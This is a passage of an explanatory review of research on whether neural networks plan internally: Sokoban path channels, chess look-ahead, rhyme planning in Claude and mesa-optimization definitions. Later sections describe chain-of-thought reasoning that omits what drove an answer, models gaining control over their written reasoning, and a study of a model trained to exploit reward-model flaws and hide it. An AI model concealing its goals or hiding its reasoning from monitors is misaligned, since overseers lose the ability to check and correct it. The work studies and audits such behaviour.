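Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the answers to these questions from one layer's 32 activations for the square. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it can do little computation of its own. These probes still did far better than probes that received the visible board instead. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined into routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate over 15 extra passes with the board unchanged.

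In selected examples, the network extended several routes at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Bush and colleagues compared this to bidirectional search, in which a program works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. The network also sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one, or switched a box's route to a different target.

To test whether the network used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its vector for the direction of travel to the activations at the start of the long route. When they redirected the agent's own walk, it took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% after random edits of similar size. When they redirected a box, the edits succeeded in 56% to 81% of trials, compared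 with 4% to 32% for random edits.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, later gave a group of AI research agents the trained network and the general question, without internet access. They divided the original paper into 11 findings. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of these, but not the bidirectional planning. The original paper had been public for over a year, so it may have been in the models' training data, though two other AI research systems recovered at most a fifth of the findings. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, so this check is not fully independent.

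### Information that predicts but does not control

Bush and colleagues made their edits on simple levels that they had designed. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on harder, standard levels that the agent cannot solve greedily. They scored each probe's predictions of the future using F1, which is high only when a probe finds most of the right cases and raises few false alarms. They then edited the activations to change the probe's answer and recorded how often the agent's behaviour changed to match.

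| What the probe reads | Prediction (F1) | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of future box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's future moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case column counts an edit as a success if it worked for at least one alternative direction that did not obviously ruin the level. Edits that would have trapped a box often failed.

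The third row shows why a probe's prediction score can mislead. The probe could predict the network's next box from its activations, but changing that information rarely changed the action. A good score doesn't show that the network uses the information to act. Activations can carry information that merely follows from a decision made elsewhere, much as a speedometer reading follows from a car's speed without affecting it.

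But a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one square, so the network still had contradictory information about the rest of the route. Strong edits could also make the agent act at random. They later got better results for the agent's moves by editing whole channels, which suggests that the probe had missed some of the information the network used.

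### How the network builds a path

At the start of the FAR.AI project, Garriga-Alonso (2023), in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, expected to find candidate plans accompanied by evaluations, which a probe might read. The 2024 study found plans but no such evaluations, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. It had found no two plans present at once, and the thinking time a level needed did not track the effort the search algorithm A* spent on it.

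Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, changed that conclusion by studying the weights. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, hold the plan. Of these, 20 each represent future box pushes in one direction, 10 each represent the agent's own moves in one direction, and 29 combine directions. A strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means the agent will push a box right from that square. Of the other 37 channels, some mark targets, some pass on the next action, and 21 are ones the researchers could not label.

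Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, then passes it to a short-term channel.

The network starts its plan from both the boxes and the targets. When a board appears, the kernels that process the input activate path channels near each box for the directions it could travel. They also work backward from each target. For example, a box that reaches a target by moving right must come from the left, so the "box right" channel becomes active on squares to the target's left.

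Other kernels then extend these fragments. One kind copies an activation to the next square in the same direction, and another starts a turn by passing it to a channel for a different direction. The first kind has larger weights, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them. The two kinds together encode part of the rules of Sokoban, because they link a push to the square where the box will end up. Negative signals from walls and targets keep the paths from continuing past them. After each move, the new view of the board erases the part of the plan that the agent has carried out.

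### Two equally good paths

To show how the network chooses a route, Taufeeque and colleagues use a level where the target is below and to the right of the box, with open floor between them. The box can go down then right, or right then down, and both routes are equally long.

By the second pass of the first time step, the channels show the beginnings of both routes, and the "down" and "right" activations on the box's square are about equally strong. Over the next few passes, the fragments lengthen and turn toward each other. The two directions compete on the box's square because each short-term channel reinforces itself and suppresses channels for other directions. By the last pass of the second time step, "down" is dominant.

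A simplified calculation shows why a small lead is enough. Let d and r be the activations for "down" and "right", let α be the strength with which each reinforces itself, and let β be the strength with which each suppresses the other. One update gives

d′ = αd − βr and r′ = αr − βd.

Adding and subtracting these equations gives

(d′ − r′)/(d′ + r′) = [(α + β)/(α − β)] × (d − r)/(d + r).

At the end of training, the average weights were about 0.5 for reinforcement and 0.2 for suppression. With these weights, each update multiplies the stronger activation's lead, as a share of the total, by 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3. A lead of 1% becomes 69% after five updates, and at the sixth the weaker activation falls below zero. This is only a rough sketch of the real network's behaviour, because the network also applies functions that limit the activations, and neighbouring squares keep contributing to them.

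If the two activations are exactly equal, the tie breaks because "down" reinforces itself slightly more strongly than "right" does. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, the competition stopped and both routes stayed active. This provides the evidence that was missing in 2024 by showing two alternatives present at once and a mechanism that selects between them.

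### Backing out of a dead end

A 20-by-20 level shows how the network abandons a path. A chain of activations grows backward from the target and reaches a junction where it could continue upward or turn left. It continues upward because the kernels that extend a path in a straight line are stronger. It then hits a wall, turns right and hits another wall.

The last wall produces a strong negative activation. The kernels that extend a path can also carry negative values, so the negative activation spreads back along the failed branch and weakens it. The alternative direction at the junction is now stronger, so the chain grows that way until it meets the path coming from the box.

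Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by forcing the activations at the last wall to be positive. The network no longer backed out, and its plan ran straight through the wall. They also made similar changes in 512 levels, at places where a plan had weakened sharply next to a negative square. Removing the negative value kept the plan from weakening 85% of the time in long-term channels and 49% of the time in short-term ones. A lower figure is expected in short-term channels because competition between directions also produces negative values there.

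### Testing the account

If path channels hold the plan, erasing their stored information should reduce the network's performance more than doing the same to other channels. The researchers replaced the activations of a group of channels with those the network would have computed from the previous view of the board alone, starting from a blank state. This removes older information but leaves the immediate computation intact.

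Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the first group is larger, the researchers also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The network therefore depends on memory, most of which is in the path channels. The smaller loss from the other channels shows that they also store some useful information.

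The researchers also edited channels to change the action the agent was about to take. Their comparison with the 2024 probes uses the probes' best-case scores.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that broadcast the next action to the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
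| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| 2024 probe for box pushes | 82.5% |
| 2024 probe for the agent's moves | 20.7% |

The top two rows provide little evidence about planning, because those channels come just before the output and would control the action even in a purely reactive network. The score for box-movement channels is more informative, though only slightly better than the earlier probe's. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included many moments when it was pushing one.

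Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar mechanisms. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, including short-term and long-term ones. It also found kernels that extend paths in both directions. Most of the networks also showed the pattern of self-reinforcement and mutual suppression. In the main network, this pattern appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

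To test the network on larger levels, the researchers replaced its final stage, which accepts only 10-by-10 boards, with a small probe that reads the next action from the last layer. The network still failed on 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions of the dead-end level, because activations faded as the path grew longer. Multiplying the kernels that update the layers' state by 1.2 prevented this fading, and the network solved the 40-by-40 version. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop.

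Impressively, the researchers could predict a repair from their account. But the repair strengthened many kernels at once, and strengthening only the path-channel kernels worked less well. The experiment more strongly supports the general diagnosis, that signals fade with distance, than the details of the mechanism.

### Does this settle whether mesa-optimizers exist?

Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". One example would prove existence, so the network's small size doesn't weaken the claim. The claim depends on whether the network fits the 2019 definition, which requires a search through a space of candidates and an explicitly represented objective that scores them.

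The network does well on the first requirement. It builds alternative path fragments before the box moves, its kernels predict where pushes lead, and the outcome depends on the competition between fragments. But the mechanism the researchers explain finds a route for one box at a time. Much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes blocking one another, and the researchers could not explain how the network decides when to switch boxes. Sometimes moving the agent by a single square changes the plan for no apparent reason. Routes compete in this account, but there is no evidence that the network compares complete solutions for all four boxes.

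The network's evaluation of plans is only partly explicit. A conventional planner stores a route separately from its score, but in this network the strength of an activation serves as both. Walls weaken activations and connected path fragments strengthen one another, so a path's value is the level at which its activations settle. In the talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this "sort of a value function" but still present the network as a concrete mesa-optimizer. The abstract of the conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious, describing a "planning-like algorithm" and mentioning neither a value function nor mesa-optimizers.

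The evidence for internal optimization is weakest on whether the network represents an objective. Some channels mark the targets, and paths grow backward from them, so the network represents where boxes should go. But the preference for putting boxes there is spread across the kernels that start, extend and stop paths. The main interventions changed the plan but not its goal. The evidence for a represented objective would be stronger if altering one component made the network plan routes to another kind of square, including routes around new obstacles.

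Part of an apparent objective can be missing from a network's representation. The reward penalises each step and the network usually finds short paths, but it does not choose between paths by their total length. Taufeeque and colleagues planted two unfinished paths in the network's state, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one because that path's activation was stronger on reaching the target. When they left three squares unfinished on the long path and two on the short one, the network chose the short one.

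So the network favours paths that connect early, and since paths normally grow one square per update, the shortest usually connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this preference as a harmless difference between the learned value and the training reward. It could equally result from the search procedure. For example, a program that explores a maze outward from the entrance, one step at a time in every direction, finds a shortest route without scoring routes by length.

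The network is therefore good evidence that training on reward alone can produce internal search, at least over routes. Whether it is a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented" in the definition, and examining the weights cannot settle how strict that reading should be.

### A comparison with the slime mould

The Sokoban network resembles the slime mould *Physarum* in a maze, although the Sokoban papers do not discuss slime moulds. In both systems, several routes exist at once, local interactions strengthen some and weaken others, and a short route usually survives even though no part of the system measures whole routes.

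The network and the slime mould differ in where paths compete. The network can extend a path across squares that no box has visited and abandon it without moving anything, so it has an element of prediction that the slime mould lacks. In the model of the slime mould, a shorter tube keeps its advantage even after both tubes are complete, whereas a short path in the network benefits mainly from connecting sooner. This is why an artificial head start could reverse the network's choice.

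An earlier result from the same project resembles the slime mould even more closely. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a recurrent network that learned to mark the route through small mazes and also worked on a larger one. As far as the author could tell from its successive outputs, the network marks dead ends as negative and spreads these marks until only the route remains. The author calls it "technically a learned optimizer" with a very limited range of goals. Even this label seems too strong, because each maze had only one route and the network therefore had no alternatives to rank.

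### How far the result extends

Some alignment researchers predicted in 2023 that networks trained on mazes or chess would not learn to apply one search procedure repeatedly. The Sokoban network, DRC(3,3), is evidence against a general version of that prediction, because it extends and prunes its paths with the same kernels on every pass. But they based the prediction largely on the limits of feedforward networks, and DRC(3,3) is recurrent.

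The network's design also suits this kind of search unusually well, because its channels match the board square by square, Sokoban's rules are mostly local, and the extra passes let a path keep growing. The four additional networks show that the result does not depend on one particular set of starting weights, but they share all of these advantages. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a feedforward network on Sokoban and in a DRC on a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they do not give a comparable account of the mechanism.

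The main network has about 1.3 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Researchers could label many of its channels by overlaying them on the board and seeing which squares became active. A language model has no board to overlay, and its possible goals are much harder to list in advance.

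## Evidence of planning in chess networks and language models

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that explores many possible continuations before each move, guided by a neural network that proposes moves and estimates who is winning. When researchers switch off the exploration and play the network's top proposal, the network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network has 109 million weights, about 80 times as many as the Sokoban network, and it chooses each move in a single pass through 15 layers, so any looking ahead has to happen within that pass.

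Unlike the Sokoban network, which learned from reward alone, Leela's network learned to predict the results of tree search. Much of its skill could therefore be amortized search, a fast response learned from earlier searches. Researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned to look ahead.

### The square of a future move

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of this network. It is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads pass information between squares. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

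They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They dropped those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for them, and those that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 remained. Their main method, activation patching, has three steps:

1. Run the network on a slightly altered board, for example one with an extra pawn. The researchers chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's.
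2. Run the network on the original board, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
3. Measure how much less likely the correct first move becomes.

If Leela chose its first move without considering the third, the third move's destination should matter no more than most other squares. In layer 10, replacing that square's activations lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations of the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

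One attention head often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first's. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between squares. Removing only the one that carries this information lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. Other heads connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of that move's destination. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, as one would expect if these heads help work out what the piece would do there. A probe identified the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

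This is strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Oddly, the square of the opponent's reply was not similarly important, even though a move's value depends on the opponent's best reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, many of which begin with a sacrifice that the opponent captures. They followed only the best line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares it with other lines, a comparison that search would require.

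### Comparing lines of play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such comparisons in 609 positions where Leela was almost evenly split between two first moves, A and B. Patching the square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A, and vice versa. So the network's choice depends partly on what each first move would lead to. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one best line.

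Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the probe's accuracy on the seventh was low. The head that carries information back from the third move does the same for the fifth in some puzzles, which suggests that the network can reuse this mechanism at different depths. But the head matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and it matters more when checkmate is near. In puzzles where the first two moves go to different squares, no single head stands out. A general search procedure would not need to vary so much with the kind of position, and Cruz concludes that the evidence cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

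A newer Leela network also seems to process its top two moves separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's activations down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to something recognizable, such as "an enemy rook covers this square". They listed the 100 features with the most influence on each of the two moves. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7% of all the features on either list. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The small overlap is consistent with a search that examines both moves, but the network's last stage scores each move from the squares where it begins and ends, so separate features could arise even if the network didn't predict what would follow either move.

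One example from Lin and colleagues shows how far the network is from systematic search. White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, a move that a program would always find if it tried every move and checked for mate. The network gives this move a probability of only 29%, behind a pawn capture at 36%. When Lin and colleagues activated the feature for an enemy rook protecting h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9%, so the defence of that square does affect the network's output. But the probability rose to 91% when they suppressed the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which has no bearing on the checkmate.

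### Solutions that the network discards

Looking ahead also does not guarantee that the network uses the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's final stage to the activations of each earlier layer to see which move the network would have played had it stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final layer. Using selection criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

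The signs of look-ahead were also present in the forgotten puzzles, although somewhat weaker. The third move's destination still had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's evaluation of its position was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

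Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safety in the last layers. To test the idea, they changed the activations in a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more with the change but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had previously got right, so the change must do more than stop the last layers from overriding a solution already found. The explanation seems broadly right, but how the last layers produce the preference is still unknown.

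When the researchers ran the engine's search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93% of its weight on the correct move. Training would have rewarded that move, so the training objective was not at fault. In these positions the network has the prediction and a favourable evaluation, but a general habit of playing safe determines the move, so this is not search in the full sense. A researcher who finds a planning mechanism therefore still has to measure how often it controls the output.

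### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Some researchers have used the word "mesa-optimizer" for a very different kind of computation. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their input and apply it without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that a transformer can do this by running a learning algorithm in its activations.

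Take a sequence in which each number is w times the one before, with a different w for every sequence. To predict the number after sₜ, one can choose the w that makes the squared error on the earlier pairs,

L(w) = ½ Σ (sᵢ₊₁ − w·sᵢ)²,

as small as possible. A single step of gradient descent from w = 0, with step size η, gives w = η Σ sᵢ₊₁sᵢ. The prediction is then

w·sₜ = η Σ sᵢ₊₁ (sᵢ·sₜ).

Each term in the prediction multiplies the current number by an earlier one and uses the result to weight whatever followed the earlier one. A simplified attention layer does this kind of calculation. For the sequence 8, 4, 2, the sum Σ sᵢ₊₁sᵢ is 4 × 8 + 2 × 4 = 40. The right step size η is one over the sum of the squared inputs, 1/(64 + 16) = 1/80, so the step gives w = 0.5 and correctly predicts 1. When the items are lists of numbers, the network needs a more complicated rescaling. Von Oswald and colleagues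 think the earlier layers compute it before the last layer takes the gradient step.

They wrote this algorithm out by hand, with six rescaling steps, and compared it with trained transformers. They could also read the rescaled inputs from the trained networks' activations, and the accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem when the data meet a certain condition.

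One could object that fitting a regression is not agency. Jenner and colleagues make a related point when they call in-context learning algorithms "quite distinct from look-ahead". The network reduces an error that its designers never programmed it to compute, so it arguably meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer. But a gradient step calculates one correction from a formula, as Demski's missile calculates one heading, without needing to generate and compare several values of w.

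The objective also measures only how well w fits numbers already in the input, so it does not reward the network for acting on the world to make those numbers easier to predict. A bad regression fit only produces bad predictions, unless another part of the system uses them to choose actions.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes represents possible rhymes before it writes the second line of a couplet, instead of improvising until the end of the line and then looking for a word that rhymes. When they gave it the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

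When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". In both cases, the earlier words in the line also changed so that the ending made sense. The model held a target that the researchers could replace, much like a destination stored in a robot, and built the line to reach it.

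The experiment is weaker evidence of search. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active, but this could reflect uncertainty about which word fits. The experiment did not show that the model drafted a line for each word and chose the better one.

The timing of a representation also affects how strongly it suggests planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes representations that a probe can detect from "causally active planning sites", where changing the activations changes the output. It cites a study that steered open models of up to 30 billion parameters and found that in most of them this site is at the last word of the line, which the next line has to rhyme with. Information there may only record the sound to match, which the model could retrieve when it reaches the end of the next line, so a particular word chosen at the line break is better evidence of a plan.

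### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply several of the criteria to one language model. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a grid. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token for each square, and reasoned in writing before choosing a step. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floor to mazes without loops. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 grids.

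The model made 97% of its moves along a shortest path on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids and was right two-thirds of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is evidence against a fixed preference for one part of the grid, such as the maze-solving mouse's preference for the top right corner.

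Arghal and colleagues next added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Three-quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key, though it made few mistakes and some would be in that direction by chance. In another layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one passed over a useless key. The model collected the key in 67% of attempts.

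Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. The layout with two paths is weak evidence for this, because a planner could take the path with the key without taking a longer route. Unnecessary detours to the key are stronger evidence, because a system planning only to reach the goal square would gain nothing from them. These detours could come from a habit or from a second goal. Moving the key behind an obstacle would help to distinguish these explanations, because the model would then have to work out a new route to the key.

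#### Reading the model's map

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations just before it began its written reasoning. They trained a probe to predict, from these activations and the coordinates of a square, whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a map. A small neural network used as the probe classified about 70% to 76% of squares correctly. A linear probe classified only 39% correctly on the grids where the neural network scored highest.

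The decoded maps usually marked the agent and the goal in the right area but spread each over several neighbouring squares, and they often missed walls. The probe's best guess for the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

A nonlinear probe can compute part of the answer itself, so its success shows that the information is present, but not necessarily in a form that the model uses. The linear probe's failure does not show that the model doesn't use the information. Linear probes on the Othello network also did badly until researchers chose better categories for them to predict.

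Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's moves made sense given its own map. A walker who misjudges where the goal is may take a wrong step while still trying to reach it. For each move, they calculated the best actions on both the decoded map and the real grid.

| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Share of mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
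|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

They conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. This is a sensible way to separate competence from motivation, but the results give the conclusion limited support. If the decoded map matched the model's internal picture of the grid, it should explain the model's moves better than the real grid does, but it explains them slightly worse at every size. Some mistakes would also fit a wrong map by chance, because two of the four directions often lead toward the goal on open ground.

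The fit improved when the researchers allowed for uncertainty by considering the three, five or ten most likely positions for the agent and the goal. The model may represent these positions imprecisely, but each added position also gives a move another chance to count as correct.

#### Reading its plan

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to read the model's next ten actions from its activations. Such a decoder might do the planning itself. If it predicted one step at a time and could see its earlier predictions, it might get the first step from the model and work out a plausible continuation. To prevent this, they used one-shot decoding, which predicts all ten steps at once so that no prediction can depend on another. They also varied the decoder's size, reasoning that a larger decoder should do better if it were solving the maze. A decoder with two layers was generally the best,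 ahead of one with four.

The two-layer decoder identified the first action 41.5% of the time from activations before the written reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. For longer plans, the activations from before the reasoning worked better. From them, the decoder got the first five actions all correct in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%. Random guessing among four directions would get all seven right 0.006% of the time.

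But agents in corridors often keep going straight, so random guessing is too easy a standard to beat. Suppose the agent repeats its previous direction 70% of the time. A decoder that read only the first action, with 41.5% accuracy, and gave the same answer for every later step would get seven actions right with probability

0.415 × 0.7⁶ ≈ 4.9%.

One-shot decoding does not prevent this, because all ten predictions can use the same information about the first action. The results are good evidence that the activations contain the next action, but weak evidence that they contain a route.

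Arghal and colleagues also patched in activations from grids where they had moved the agent or the goal. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map did not change the model's behaviour. Patching changed behaviour only when it covered all layers at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or at the last token before the action. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and replacing every layer at the last token is almost the same as replacing its answer, so neither intervention isolates a plan between the input and the answer. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary and leave the causal question open. By comparison, editing the Sokoban network's plan changed where it pushed its boxes.

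### Written and unwritten reasoning

The grid-world model, GPT-OSS-20B, may have done some of its planning in text. A reasoning model can write down a route, detect that a wall blocks it, and try another. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this written chain of thought from latent reasoning, which takes place within the activations. If GPT-OSS-20B wrote out a route, it then needed only the next step from the text. This could explain why, after the model had reasoned, its next action became easier to decode while the map and the longer plans became harder.

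Written search is much easier to study because a reader can see the candidates, the predicted results and the reasons for rejecting an option. But the text may leave out something that influenced the choice. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes difficult medical diagnoses that models could not make without written reasoning. The patient's sex strongly affected the answer, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned it. So even when a model depends on its written reasoning, that reasoning can omit something that matters. To test whether a written comparison controls a choice, researchers have to edit the comparison and see whether the choice changes.

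Models are also becoming better at reasoning without writing out a chain of thought. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improve this ability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

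Draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. The post also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times. Like the Sokoban network, such a model could repeat a search procedure without storing a separate copy for each pass.

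A model may get better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning because it searches more internally or because it recognizes more problems at sight. Either way, the text it does write becomes a less complete record of how it reaches its answers. If a model can solve a small maze without writing anything, the absence of alternatives from its written reasoning is weak evidence that it considered none.

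### Looking for an unknown objective

In all these experiments the researchers began with a goal in mind, such as checkmate, a rhyme or a square on a grid. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied the harder case of a hidden goal in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training, including by exploiting their supposed flaws. The training documents described 52 invented flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this.

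Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. They combined several methods, including searching the training data, trying to get the model to disclose the objective in conversation, and using tools to find features in its activations. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

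The model also exploited the five flaws for which it had received no such training. Forty-seven separate habits would not produce that, so it had learned something more general about getting high scores from reward models. It could still have been following a fixed rule to do whatever the documents said reward models rate highly, and the game did not test whether it compared possible answers. The auditors' success is encouraging, but the training documents described the flaws outright, and there would be no such description if an objective arose by accident.

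## Whether having a goal is a fact about a system or a way of describing it

Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a model, so when their auditors reported it, everyone could agree that they were right. Nobody can check a claimed objective this way for a moth, a bacterium or a network that picks one up by accident.

One philosophical tradition holds that attributing a goal to a system is choosing a way to predict its behaviour, and that there is no further fact about whether the system has one. Sceptics add that no measurement of goals could be objective. Other philosophers and biologists think it is a fact that living things have goals, because living things keep themselves in existence.

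### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the system's make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance works from what its parts are for, and expects an alarm clock to ring at seven because its owner set it for seven. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

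Dennett holds that the intentional stance is justified wherever it predicts well. Okasha explains that, on this view, it is a mistake to ask whether a behaviour really stems from beliefs and desires or only looks as if it does.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses Dennett's examples of a falling stone and a thermostat. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

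For Dennett's last example, a game-playing computer, Orseau and colleagues choose the policy network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. Yet they call this network entirely reactive when it plays without tree search. The intentional stance therefore applies equally well whether or not a system searches.

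### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. A device hypothesis describes a system by a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis describes it by a goal, and assumes that it usually takes one of the best actions for that goal. An observer who starts with even odds computes

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability that the agent hypotheses together gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device hypotheses gave to it.

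One test of this idea used an object moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. A device could react only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move. With 24 such situations and four possible responses to each, there are about 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal.

| Path | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
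| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the efficient journey to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. The last row shows a weakness of the method. The observer has to choose between two kinds of hypothesis, and neither predicts random movement well.

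The result also depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. In a further test, the object headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The agent description was strongly favored if the agent hypotheses allowed a change of goal, but if they didn't, the same moves looked more like those of a device.

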